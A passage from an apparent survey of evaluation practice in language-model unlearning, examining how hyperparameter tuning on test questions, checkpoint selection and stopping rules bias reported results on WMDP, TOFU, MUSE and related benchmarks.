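Dang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern within one method. Their control, which steers along a random direction, appears in three results tables for Mistral-7B, apparently with c set to 19, 17 and 16 to match the other rows. Its WMDP accuracy in these tables is 25.5%, 25.5% and 27.3%, and its MMLU accuracy is 53.6%, 55.9% and 56.8%. Changing c clearly affected the retain score, but its effect on the forget score was barely detectable.

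### Settings that fit the questions

A configuration can also do systematically better on the benchmark's questions than on the rest of the field. Tuning on the forget questions can be legitimate on TOFU, because those questions are the data to remove. WMDP's questions are only a proxy for knowledge of a field, so a setting that works on them alone has failed to unlearn that field.

The most direct way to fit a method to a benchmark is to train on its questions. Li and colleagues trained on papers and code, not on the WMDP questions. Batorski and Swoboda state in an appendix that their forget set for WMDP consists of the WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions, which they turn into prompts that include the answer options. They then measure forgetting by accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and report that it falls to 25% while MMLU drops from 65% to 53%. WMDP-Bio accuracy could fall this far even if the model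 kept the rest of its virology knowledge. Neither a smaller hyperparameter search nor a confidence interval would rule this out.

On TOFU, the sign of fitting is subtler. The winning loss overshoots the goal, which is to match a retrained model. A retrained model's answers still share some words with the right answers about authors it never saw, because the questions give hints. On the 5% task, it scores 0.39 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and gives the right answers an average probability of 0.15. The model trained with EvoMU's loss scores about 0 on ROUGE-L and 0.01 on probability. Its model utility is 0.65, compared with 0.62 for both the original and the retrained model. The search score rewards ever lower forget metrics and gives no credit for resembling the retrained model, so one would expect the search to find such a loss. Batorski and Swoboda partly attribute the loss's strength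 to its directly targeting the probability metric that TOFU uses.

They also tested for overfitting by applying the loss found on TOFU-5% unchanged to other benchmarks. On TOFU-10% it matched the 0.58 utility of the loss EvoMU had found for that task, with slightly less forgetting. This is weak evidence of generality because, as Koh and colleagues note, the 5% split is a subset of the 10% split, so half of the forget questions had already guided the search, although on a different base model. On WMDP the transferred loss left biology accuracy at 33% instead of 25% and kept MMLU at 62% instead of 53%. This is a milder version of the same trade-off, and arguably a better one.

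The transferred loss failed on MUSE's news articles. The model scored 42.2 for word-for-word recall, compared with 18.6 using the loss found for that task and 20.8 for the retrained model. Its score on PrivLeak, MUSE's privacy metric, was −99.8, compared with 4.4 using the task's own loss (0 is ideal). Batorski and Swoboda attribute the failure to the difference between long articles and TOFU's short answers. That is plausible, but the loss would also fail if the search had overfitted to TOFU's metrics. To separate the two explanations, they would need new questions about the same kind of forgotten material.

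Tuning on one metric can also hide damage that another would reveal. Yang and colleagues ranked their runs by a deviation score,

deviation = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

where "forget" and "retain" are the model's extraction strength, a measure of how readily it completes an answer, on the forget data and the retain data. They gave GradDiff seven tuning runs on the one-billion-parameter Llama. Their summary of the statistical metrics rose from 5.2 for the original model to 6.1 for the winner. They also had a language model judge the fluency, relevance and correctness of the answers to forget questions, and that rating fell from 5.0 to 0.23. Some of the fall is desirable, since a model that has forgotten an author should get the facts wrong, but the best-rated methods on the same model scored above 7. The judge was reacting to answers that had stopped being usable, and the score that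 picked the winner gave no hint of it.

EvoMU's search is adaptive, because its language model reads the results of each round before writing the next candidates. The formula for E_k assumes instead that all k candidates exist before any is scored. In the worst case, this feedback lets the bias grow with √k instead of √(ln k), because each score gives a little information about the test and the searcher can combine this information across rounds. The worst case seems unlikely on TOFU, where a loss function has only a few coefficients and uses only average probabilities for a batch, which leaves almost no room to store information about individual questions.

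### Searching harder for one's own method

Tuning on the reported benchmark distorts comparisons mainly when some methods gain more from it than others, which is often the case. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one is tuned over 27 configurations while the other is run once at its published default. If the errors are independent, the tuned method will lead by an average of 2.6 points on WMDP-Bio and 2.1 points on WMDP-Cyber. GUARD-IT's lead over RMU on WMDP-Cyber, discussed earlier, was 1.7 points. An uneven search could produce a lead of that size, though this calculation is not evidence of how Turani and colleagues chose GUARD-IT's settings.

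Koh and colleagues tuned the loss weight for every method, which is more than many papers do. They kept most of the competing methods' other settings at values from earlier work, such as β = 0.5 for NPO, but tuned the softmax temperature of their own method. They say they chose that temperature mostly by forget quality.

The extra search could account for nearly all of their method's lead over NPO on the 10% TOFU task with the one-billion-parameter model. Their method has a forget quality of 0.32 and NPO has 0.094. These p-values correspond to largest gaps between the truth-ratio curves of 27 questions in 400 and 35 in 400, or 0.068 and 0.088, so the lead is 0.02. The standard error of such a gap is at most about 0.035. Suppose, for illustration, that each method had seven loss weights and theirs had three temperatures for each weight. The expected gain from luck would be 1.35 standard errors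 for the best of 7 settings and 1.89 for the best of 21. The difference, 0.54 standard errors, is at most about 0.019.

This probably overstates the role of luck, since the grid sizes are invented and the errors overlap. Their method also lost less model utility than NPO (3.5% against 6.6%), which a lucky p-value doesn't explain. On the larger Llama 2-7B, NPO had the better average product even though their method got the longer search.

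Dang and colleagues similarly tuned some hyperparameters and fixed others. They searched over the retain weights of their baselines but kept β at 0.1, SimNPO's offset at 0 and RMU's c at 6.5. For their own additive variant on Zephyr, they searched over c and chose values from 14 to 23, depending on the concept.

Dorna and colleagues made the clearest attempt at parity, capping each method at 27 trials. Some of their grids have fewer, but this barely changes the expected gain from luck. E_k is 1.87 for GradDiff's 20 configurations and 2.00 for 27, a difference of less than 0.2 points on a test like WMDP-Bio. An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee an equally good search, because 27 trials over three settings allow only three values of each and can miss the good one. In the WMDP paper, SCRUB had 18 configurations and RMU perhaps 90, which gave RMU an advantage from luck of only about 0.65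 standard errors. A badly placed search range could have hurt SCRUB far more.

Good hyperparameter values vary a great deal between tasks and models. For NPO, Koh and colleagues chose a forgetting weight of 1,000 on the 5% TOFU task and 0.2 on the 1% task, with the same three-billion-parameter Llama. The weights for their own method stayed between 0.025 and 0.15 across all nine combinations of model and task, which may be an advantage for users. Dang and colleagues chose different retain weights for Zephyr and Mistral, although Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. For gradient ascent with one of the retain losses, the two weights were 60 and 60 on Zephyr and 50 and 40 on Mistral.

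Yang and colleagues focus on this instability. They needed up to seven tuning runs to find good settings for a method, and they report that these settings did not carry over to a new model or dataset, which took about six more runs. With identical hyperparameters, their Qwen model over-unlearned more than their Llama model of similar size. A baseline that uses default hyperparameters from another model is therefore at a real disadvantage, in addition to missing the chance gains from picking the best of several runs.

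Their evidence is mixed. On WMDP and MUSE, they generally found good settings faster by starting from the best TOFU settings than by starting from scratch, and they note that the NPO defaults were already near a good region. So defaults are a reasonable starting point for a search, but they shouldn't replace it.

Their remedy is to train fewer models and average the weights. One version trains two unlearned models, tries six to eight mixtures of them with the original, and keeps the best. This cut computing time by about 70% on TOFU. However, each mixture is evaluated on the benchmark, so the procedure replaces training runs with extra selection. The improvements in their statistical summary range from 0.7% to 38%, and luck could account for the smallest. It is more encouraging that the language-model judge's rating, which did not guide the search, rose in 41 of 42 combinations of method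 and model.

Batorski and Swoboda ran a large grid search on TOFU-10% for SimNPO, the strongest competitor to their method, EvoMU, and report that even SimNPO's best configurations stayed well below EvoMU. This addresses the concern that baselines were left untuned, but only for one competing method on one task.

### Is reusing a test set harmful in practice?

A fair objection is that machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years without obvious harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar et al., 2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants submit repeatedly against a public test set and a separate set that nobody can tune on decides the final ranking. It compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, across many kinds of data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania,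 Miller et al., 2019) offered an explanation based on image classifiers, which agree with one another much more often than their accuracies alone would imply. It proved that such agreement limits overfitting. This is the effect of √(1 − ρ) in the formula above.

The objection holds for large effects. RMU's 32.5-point fall on WMDP-Bio is ten times the largest bias in the table for that test, and E_k grows so slowly that a thousand equally good configurations would add only about 3.2 standard errors. The objection is weaker for small differences between methods. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the best of 27 equally good classifiers gains about 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 on WMDP-Bio. Image classifiers are also protected because their shared knowledge makes their predictions agree, and unlearned models near chance share much less knowledge.

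Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied conditions closer to these, with small datasets and noisy selection scores. They found that overfitting the selection score often reduced performance by about as much as the difference between one learning algorithm and another. More recently, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes. They found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

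Unlearning also differs from image classification in what a good score means. Breaking a classifier doesn't raise its accuracy on thousands of unseen images, so tuning for accuracy mostly produces better classifiers. A forget score falls when the model loses the knowledge, but also when it loses the ability to read the question or starts avoiding certain answer letters. Tuning for a low forget score can produce any of these outcomes, and only the retain score limits the last two. When a team allows the retain score to drop by ten points, as Koh and colleagues did on WMDP, there is a lot of room for tuning to select a model that scores low without having lost the knowledge.

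## How much depends on which training checkpoint is reported?

Every update in an unlearning run produces a slightly different model, and a results table reports scores for only one of them. The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot because, in several published runs, the scores barely change at first and then change greatly within one epoch (one pass through the forget data).

### How the scores move during a run

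*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tried to make two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, forget Elon Musk. It trained them on 300 question-answer pairs about him for up to three epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. It tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 5 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of one in five. The table shows one run of gradient ascent on Llama.

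| Epoch | Forget perplexity | Retain perplexity | Perplexity on a general utility set | Word overlap with the right forget answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 57.6 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹² | 186.6 | 0.04 |

After one epoch, the model still answered questions about Musk almost as well as before. After two, it gave the right token a probability of about one in 48 billion. An even guess among Llama 3's tokens would give it about one in 128,000, so the model had learnt to avoid the right answers. It had begun to do the same on the retain set. Between the two checkpoints, the model may have lost the ability to answer questions about Musk and little else, but no checkpoint from that period was saved.

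Part of the cause is the loss function. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calculates that ordinary prediction error exerts a total push of 2(1 − q) on the model's raw output scores, where q is the probability of the target token. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push but keeps its size. The push is only 0.1 when the model is 95% sure of an answer, but it grows to 1 when q is 50% and to 1.9 when q is 5%. Forgetting therefore accelerates, and the push stays near 2 however small q becomes. The usual optimizers rescale each update, so real runs won't follow the formula exactly, but it gives reason to expect a slow start followed by a collapse.

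Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, a method whose loss doesn't have this property. It trains the model to answer "No idea" and measures the model's distance from that answer with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Its push is q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q), where q is now the probability of the refusal token. The push is close to 0 at the start, rises to a maximum of about 0.31, and returns to 0 once the model has learned to refuse.

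Sudden jumps also occur outside language models. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) made Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model, unable to transcribe one speaker. They measured its word error rate, the percentage of words it gets wrong, capped at 100%. The error rate on that speaker stayed fairly stable for the first epochs and then jumped. They meant to stop at 75%, but with their method, OrthoGrad, the reported error on the unlearned speaker was 96.2%, averaged over five speakers, up from 11.1% before unlearning.

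Shamsian and colleagues argue that the jump makes the exact threshold unimportant, because a run usually crosses the whole range from 60% to 80% within a single epoch. They are right about the threshold, but the interval between checks then determines which model the paper reports, and that interval is just as arbitrary. OrthoGrad's error rate on other speakers rose only from 11.1% to 14.0% despite the overshoot. SCRUB, a rival method, ended at 100% for all speakers, including the unlearned one. More frequent checks might have found a better SCRUB model or shown that none existed.

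In the image-classifier results, the same stopping rule selected checkpoints with very different accuracies. A vision transformer had to forget 5,000 random training images, and training was to stop once its accuracy on them fell to about 81.1%, the original model's accuracy on unseen images. OrthoGrad stopped at 81.0%, with 78.2% on unseen images. Plain gradient ascent stopped at 24.2% on average, with 21.1% on unseen images. Because 24.2% is far below the target, the result reflects how coarsely the run was sampled more than what gradient ascent can do at 81%.

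Some runs are smoother. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) stops raising the model's prediction error on a forget example once that error reaches the level typical of comparable text the model never trained on. In a 50-step run on MUSE's news articles, the forget error rose from 1.53 at step 40 to 1.80 at step 50, and the retain error rose from 1.60 to 1.85, without a sudden jump in either. But the 0.25 rise in retain error over those ten steps is more than twice the largest difference between the final retain errors of H2DF, SimNPO and GradDiff, which lie within 0.12 of one another.

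### Checkpoints with the same forget score

Two checkpoints can also have the same forget score but differ in ways it doesn't measure. Singh and colleagues tested this with relearning, in which they briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on other data and checked whether the forgotten facts came back. Their forget set has 100 questions about minor historical topics. They counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any of several rewordings correctly. The table gives the percentage of facts remembered when they stopped unlearning after 200 steps, their default, or after 400.

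| Method | Before relearning, 200 steps | Before relearning, 400 steps | After relearning on the retain set, 200 steps | After relearning on the retain set, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 1 | 53 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 2 | 51 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 11 | 24 | 23 |
| JensUn | 0 | 1 | 23 | 3 |

KL-Div also trains toward a refusal, but it uses an ordinary divergence instead of JensUn's bounded one. Before relearning, no method's score changed by more than one question between the 200-step and 400-step checkpoints. After relearning, JensUn scored 23% at the 200-step checkpoint and 3% at the 400-step one. That gap is too large to be explained by the sample of 100 questions, although each figure comes from a single run. The claim that only JensUn resists relearning therefore depends on the 400-step model, since at 200 steps JensUn did no better than RMU against this attack. Singh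 and colleagues report both checkpoints, so readers can make this comparison.

Results also depend on how long the relearning attack runs. The evaluators searched for the number of relearning steps that recovered the most knowledge and chose 600. In a stronger test, they relearned on questions from two of the five topics and asked about the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Stopping at 200 steps would have made the model look more robust, with a third as many correct answers as at 1,000.

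### Stopping rules in use

The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is to train for a fixed number of epochs. Singh and colleagues use 10 on their own dataset, the default in Dorna and colleagues' library. Their main results on RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting famous people, use 5. Doubling this to 10 for the best methods increased forgetting for most of them, lowered retain scores a little and hardly changed general ability. The 5-epoch results therefore understate how much forgetting most of these methods can achieve.

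Even when the number of training steps is fixed, tuning the learning rate in effect chooses a stopping point, because a higher rate works much like a longer run. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, gradient ascent left a forget score of 73.3% at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.3% at 7 × 10⁻⁸. At the higher rate, the retain score on the same kind of question was zero.

*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025), a study of prompts that mix forget and retain questions, follows MUSE's convention of using the retrained model to choose the checkpoint. Training runs for up to 10 epochs and stops as soon as the retain score falls below the retrained model's. If that never happens, the paper reports epoch 10. On the news articles, GradDiff stopped after epoch 7 and NPO with the same retain term ran to epoch 10. On the books, both stopped after epoch 1. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO stopped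 after epoch 1 on both datasets. When a method's retain score falls below the retrained model's during the first epoch, there is no earlier checkpoint to report, so the rule may select a badly damaged model.

On TOFU, the same team ran each method for 5 and for 10 epochs and kept the better checkpoint. Across 12 methods and three forget sets, they kept the 10-epoch checkpoint 23 times and the 5-epoch one 13 times. They selected by the harmonic mean of three metrics that also appear in the results: model utility, forget efficacy, and separability, which measures how much better the model answers the retain question than the forget question when one prompt contains both. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest component. On the 5% task, GradDiff's chosen checkpoint had a utility of 0.106, a forget efficacy of 0.908 and a separability of 0.0063, giving a mean of 0.018. If the other checkpoint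 had a utility of 0.5 and the same efficacy, it would still lose if its separability were just 0.0004 lower. For baselines like this one, a practically meaningless difference in separability can therefore determine whether the reported model is broken or working.

Maharjan and Liu instead look for the strongest forgetting among checkpoints that still work, in three steps:

1. Discard checkpoints that still produce Musk's name when asked about him directly.
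2. Discard checkpoints that have collapsed, meaning that the text degenerates into repeated punctuation or the utility perplexity exceeds a soft limit of 100.
3. Of the rest, take the one with the highest forget perplexity.

This rule tends to choose a model close to collapse, because forget perplexity keeps rising until the model breaks. For gradient ascent on Llama, it picked epoch 2 from the table above. A run at twice the learning rate had reached a forget perplexity of 4,134 after one epoch, with far less damage to the retain set and a utility perplexity of 14.9, compared with 57.6 for the selected model. That run's model may have failed the name test. If it passed, the rule rejected it because its forget perplexity was 4,134 rather than 48 billion, a difference that hardly matters if the goal is to remove the facts. Maharjan and Liu conclude that Llama forgot only through catastrophic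 damage to its weights, but the selection rule is partly responsible for that result.

The numeric part of the rule also doesn't reproduce most of their choices. In four of six combinations of model and method, another listed checkpoint has a higher forget perplexity that is still under the limit of 100. The checks on the text itself may explain this, but the reported results don't include the outcomes of those checks.

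One of these choices affects a main finding. Maharjan and Liu describe Musk to the unlearned Qwen model without naming him, and ask which other fact is about the same person. At GradDiff's chosen checkpoint, epoch 2, the model named Musk in 89.6% of its reasoning traces. They report that this rate stays near 100% until the model collapses, and give GradDiff's epoch 3 as the example. But utility perplexity rose only from 11.6 at epoch 2 to 13.7 at epoch 3, still far below the limit. Retain perplexity rose from 18.7 to 120.5, which looks like serious damage. Whether Qwen can forget Musk without collapsing therefore depends on which of the two measures defines collapse.

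Yao fixed a rule before the full evaluation. H2DF gives each forget example a lower target, the median prediction error of matched text from outside the training data. For each saved checkpoint t, Yao computes r_t, the share of 200 validation examples still below their targets, and selects

t* = the checkpoint for which |r_t − 0.5| is smallest

Yao calls this a practical heuristic. Its rationale is that about half of the examples would fall below the median if the model treated forgotten text like text it had never seen. In the main run, r_t was 57.5% at step 40 and 28% at step 50, so the rule chose step 40. With 200 examples, the standard error of a share near 50% is 3.5 points, too small for chance to explain that choice.

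The rule worked less well when Yao repeated the run with other unlearning seeds. For the three seeds, it selected steps 40, 50 and 50, with forget errors of 1.53, 0.96 and 1.53. In the second run, 93% of the examples were still below their targets when training ended at step 50, so even the best available checkpoint, which the rule selected, was not good.

### One run, three results

In this invented example, a researcher applies unlearning to a model that starts with a forget score of 80% and a retain score of 66%, and saves six checkpoints. The retrained model scores 30% and 60%, respectively.

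| Checkpoint | Forget score | Retain score | Rule that reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 78% | 66% | |
| Epoch 2 | 71% | 65% | |
| Epoch 4 | 55% | 62% | |
| Epoch 6 | 31% | 57% | Stop once the retain score is below the retrained model's |
| Epoch 8 | 12% | 48% | Strongest forgetting with a retain score of at least 40% |
| Epoch 10 | 4% | 33% | Fixed length of 10 epochs |

The same run yields a forget score of 31%, 12% or 4%, depending on the rule for choosing a checkpoint. If one paper used the first rule and another used the last, the second paper's method would seem to forget 27 points more, even if the methods were identical. Small changes within a rule also matter. Raising the floor from 40% to 50% moves the middle result from 12% to 31%, and reading the MUSE convention as reporting the last checkpoint before the retain score crosses the threshold gives 55%.

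Here the 31% checkpoint matches the retrained model most closely, so it is arguably the best of the six. A reader who sees only the forget column would find the 4% checkpoint most impressive.

### Stopping without a retrained model

The MUSE rule needs the retrained model's retain score. A benchmark can supply this score, but a company that has received a deletion request has no retrained model. If it had one, it could release that model and skip unlearning. Results that use this rule therefore show what a method can achieve when its stopping point is chosen using a score the company would not have.

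A company can't take its stopping point from a benchmark. In Jeung and colleagues' runs, NPO with a retain term stopped after epoch 10 on the news articles but after epoch 1 on the books, with the same learning rate and batch size. A company that used the news stopping point on the books would have trained for far too long.

One substitute is the original model's retain score, since the retrained model should score about the same on data that both were trained on. On TOFU, the two have the same model utility. Nearly every method loses some retention early, so a rule that allowed no loss would stop almost at once, and a looser rule needs a tolerance that somebody has to choose.

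Shamsian and colleagues use the original model's accuracy on unseen images as the target accuracy for the forget images. This suits the removal of random examples, because a model retrained without those images would not have seen them either. It works less well for removing a whole field of knowledge, such as virology, because there is no obvious unseen equivalent to measure accuracy on.

Yao's rule relies on text from outside the training data, which a company could collect, but its weak point is how well that text matches the forget set. Yao bounds the sampling error: with n calibration examples, every estimated share of the distribution is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 14 percentage points with 100 examples and 3.5 with the 1,521 that Yao used, if they all went into one group. Splitting the examples by length or topic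 improves the match but makes each group smaller, which loosens the bound. As Yao notes, the bound doesn't cover a mismatch, so collecting more text that doesn't match the forget set won't correct the target.

### Who gets to choose the stopping point

Methods forget at different speeds, so comparing them at the same step count can mean measuring one before it has started forgetting and another after it has collapsed. This is a good reason to let each method stop at its own best point, and Maharjan and Liu give the same reason for not imposing one learning rate on all methods. But if researchers pick the best checkpoint only for the new method, they inflate its lead, just as they would by giving it extra hyperparameter tuning. It is fairer to give every method the same choice of checkpoints, as Jeung and colleagues did with 5 and 10 epochs, though a method's best checkpoint may still fall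 between those two.

Comparing methods at equal forgetting is a better test, and Yao's figures show how much it can change the result. One experiment removes H2DF's upper limit, the part of the loss that pushes an example's error back down when it gets too high. At step 40, retain error was 1.598 with the limit and 1.790 without it, a gap of 0.19. But the version with the limit had also forgotten less, with a forget error of 1.530 against 1.711. It reached a forget error of 1.711 about two-thirds of the way from step 40 to step 50, when its retain error was about 1.77 by linear interpolation. At equal forgetting, the limit therefore lowers retain error by only about 0.02.

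A rougher version of this calculation applies to H2DF's lead over gradient ascent on MUSE, where H2DF's retain error is 1.67 and gradient ascent's is 2.02. Gradient ascent also reached a higher forget error, 1.87 against 1.56. In H2DF's last ten steps, retain error rose by 0.94 for each unit increase in forget error. At that rate, reaching a forget error of 1.87 would have raised H2DF's retain error to about 1.96 and cut its lead from 0.35 to 0.06. The rate comes from one run and 200 examples, so the remaining lead could be larger or could vanish. Yao does not say whether the validation screen also chose the checkpoint for gradient ascent. Knowing this would help to separate the method's contribution to the original gap from the effect of stopping it earlier.

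## When is held-out validation needed, and what would it change?

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning needs the separation between validation set and test set that is usual elsewhere in machine learning.

Dorna and colleagues think held-out validation is often unnecessary in unlearning. Ordinary training keeps test data apart because the model will later face inputs it has never seen, whereas the task in TOFU and MUSE is to remove one known set of data. In their view, a researcher may test the model on that set, adjust the settings and test again before releasing the model. They advise against tuning on any measure that needs either a retrained model or unseen data from the same distribution as the forget set, because developers can't realistically expect to have them. That excludes TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak as tuning scores.

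Thaker and colleagues argue that a benchmark without held-out questions encourages methods that fit the test. They built one such method for TOFU, a filter that searches for the names of the forgotten authors and replaces the response with a refusal. This works because every question-answer pair names the author it is about. The filter blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% on the 10% task, where one pair gives only a surname. It blocked no retain questions. The filter does not remove any information about the forgotten authors from the model.

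Thaker and colleagues' example on WMDP is a published method, ECO, which trains a classifier to recognize forget questions and corrupts them before the model processes them. Its first version trained the classifier on the benchmark's own questions. The evaluation software opens every prompt with a line naming the subject, and the MMLU subjects generally included the word "college" while the WMDP subjects did not, so the classifier learned to look for that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing. A test split doesn't prevent this kind of fitting. They cite two papers that trained on the test split of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and then reported results on it.

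Which argument applies depends on whether the forget questions are everything the model must lose or only a sample of it.

### Deleting known data

Suppose a company must delete 400 question-answer pairs, and its unlearned model still reproduces 3% of the answers. That 3% is measured on all the data in the request. The best of 27 WMDP scores looks too good because the questions are treated as a sample of a larger field, and a configuration can do well on a sample by luck. Here there is no larger field, so the configuration with the lowest score did remove the most, at least in that run. To this extent Dorna and colleagues are right.

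The argument is weaker when the wording of the questions matters. Someone who asks for deletion wants the facts gone however a user phrases the question. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrasing the questions could raise the scores of unlearned models tenfold. The company can tune on the 400 pairs, but it needs wordings it did not tune on to learn whether the facts are gone. MUSE has a similar problem, because its questions about a book are only some of those a reader could ask.

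Readers also need published results to show how a method would perform on their own data, which requires holding out a whole forget set. A researcher could choose the settings while removing 20 TOFU authors, then apply them unchanged to 20 other authors. The standard TOFU tasks don't allow this because the authors in the 5% task are also in the 10% task, but researchers can build separate forget sets from the benchmark's 200 authors. If users would retune for every deletion request, the researcher should instead repeat the whole search on the second forget set and report how well it performs.

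Excluding the measures that need a retrained model also has a drawback. Dorna and colleagues tuned each method on the harmonic mean of a memorization score, where higher means less remembered, and a utility score. GradDiff's selected configuration scored 0.97 and 0.79, for a mean of 0.87, the highest of the eight methods. The retrained model scored 0.31 and 0.99, for a mean of 0.47, below six of the eight methods. A search that maximizes this mean will therefore tend to overshoot the retrained model, as EvoMU's did. When Dorna and colleagues added a privacy score, which compares each model with the retrained one, GradDiff's mean fell to 0.009 and it came last.

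A tuning score can approximate the comparison without a retrained model. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, did this for image classifiers. They tuned five unlearning methods separately for each network width, because the published settings suited only the standard width. For each configuration they computed

validation score = (1 − λ) × (distance from the goal) + λ × (rise in error on validation images)

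where lower is better and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight general accuracy gets. The rise in error is relative to the original model, and they count any improvement as zero so that the search has no reason to chase it.

When the goal is privacy, the distance is the gap between the average loss on the forget images and on validation images of the same classes, because a classifier that had never seen the forget images should have about the same loss on both. When the goal is to undo the effect of biased training examples, the distance is the negative of the error rate on the forget images, because the model should stop giving them their old labels.

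Alon and Dar then report general accuracy on a separate test set and, for privacy, how well an attacker can tell forget images from test images by their losses. This is a harder check than the tuning score, since two sets of losses can have the same average and still be distinguishable. The forget images are used in both the tuning and the results, which is acceptable under Dorna and colleagues' argument. The tuning and the results use different images to measure general accuracy and to stand in for unseen data.

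This works well for image classifiers because unseen images of the same classes are easy to find. Matching text is harder to collect, which is also the main weakness of Yao's H2DF.

### Removing a field of knowledge

WMDP's questions are a sample of a field, so the argument for tuning on known data doesn't apply to them. Dorna and colleagues name only TOFU and MUSE when they call such tuning permissible. For hazardous knowledge, neither side gives a reason to choose settings using the same questions that produce the reported score.

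Thaker and colleagues' classifier for WMDP shows why researchers use the test questions anyway. They first trained it on the papers and code that the benchmark intends for training, and it distinguished WMDP questions from MMLU questions no better than chance, which they attributed to the difference between articles and multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. In the table, lower is better for the WMDP columns and higher is better for MMLU.

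| Zephyr with the classifier, tested on | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, including the training half | 32.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 55.7% |
| The held-out half only | 31.7% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 54.1% |

Slightly less hazardous knowledge got through on the held-out half than on the training half, and all three differences are small enough to be chance. If the classifier had merely memorized its training questions, more would have got through on the held-out half. But the held-out questions had the same format as the training ones. A random split like this would not have exposed ECO's reliance on the word "college", because that word would have appeared in both halves.

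*LLM Unbranding* follows a fuller protocol on a problem of the same kind. Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unbranding*, try to stop a model from naming a brand, or describing it recognizably, while it keeps its general knowledge of the product. Nobody can list every prompt that might bring up Coca-Cola, so any set of prompts is a sample. They cover 20 brands and four models, and divide their prompts into training, validation and evaluation sets that share no question text. They tune four baselines, NPO, SimNPO, GradDiff and gradient ascent, separately for each brand:

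1. Unlearn the brand with five learning rates and with one to eight epochs, which gives 40 configurations.
2. Test each configuration on 40 new prompts about the brand, 100 general instructions and 20 factual questions. A language model judges whether the responses give the brand away, whether the facts are right, and how good each response is on a scale of 1 to 5.
3. Reject any configuration whose average quality is below 4.5 on any of the three groups of prompts.
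4. Of the rest, choose the one with the highest selection score.
5. If none passes, take the three with the highest quality and choose among them by selection score.

The selection score is

S = 0.5 × (1 − average of the two leak rates) + 0.3 × (retain accuracy) + 0.2 × (factual accuracy)

where the two leak rates are the shares of responses that name the brand and that describe it recognizably.

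Keeping the evaluation prompts out of the tuning removes selection bias from the reported numbers, but it doesn't ensure a good choice of configuration. With 40 prompts, a leak rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, which adds a chance error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 to S. On the evaluation prompts, SimNPO lowered the rate at which Llama named the brand from 50.5% to 39.2%, and the rate at which it gave a recognizable description from 37.1% to 23.0%. Together these reductions improved S by about 0.06, so the chance error in one configuration's score is about half the size of SimNPO's gain. Part of that error cancels when configurations are compared, because they all answer the same prompts. The gradient ascent models that this procedure chose for Llama named the brand 54.4% of the time, more often than the original model did.

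The quality floor may also explain why the baselines achieved so little. Ożóg and colleagues introduced it because many configurations collapsed into repetition or refusals. The original Mistral model averaged only 4.54 on the evaluation prompts, so unlearning had almost no room to lower quality before reaching the floor.

The paper's own method, MUTE, searches for an instruction to place before every conversation and doesn't change the weights. It tries up to 96 instructions for each brand and model and selects on the training prompts, with no validation set and no quality floor. Selecting on training data doesn't bias the reported result, because the evaluation prompts were new to every method and overfitting would only have made MUTE do worse on them. The missing quality floor matters more, because MUTE's responses on Mistral averaged 4.12 for quality, below the level that its competitors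 had to reach on validation data. MUTE has a large lead in forgetting (it named the brand in 8% of responses, against 35% to 41% for the baselines), but it and the baselines were tuned under different rules.

Ożóg and colleagues also compared two versions of MUTE's search, and the one that did better on the training prompts was not clearly better on unseen prompts. The first version builds new instructions from the best found in any earlier round, the second only from those in the latest round. On the training prompts, the first improved on its starting instructions in 35 of 60 searches and the second in 26. On unseen prompts, the first version's instructions led to the brand being named less often (5.75% against 6.27%) but described recognizably more often (17.87% against 17.37%), and to fewer correct answers to factual questions (55.2% against 56.3%).

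### What the model should keep

Both kinds of unlearning need unseen data to test what the model retains. A company may know exactly which 400 pairs the model must forget, but the model must keep all its other abilities, and no benchmark covers all of them. Dorna and colleagues describe the retain set as data used both to preserve performance and to measure it. If a method is scored on the same retain examples it trained on, the score partly reflects how well it learned those examples.

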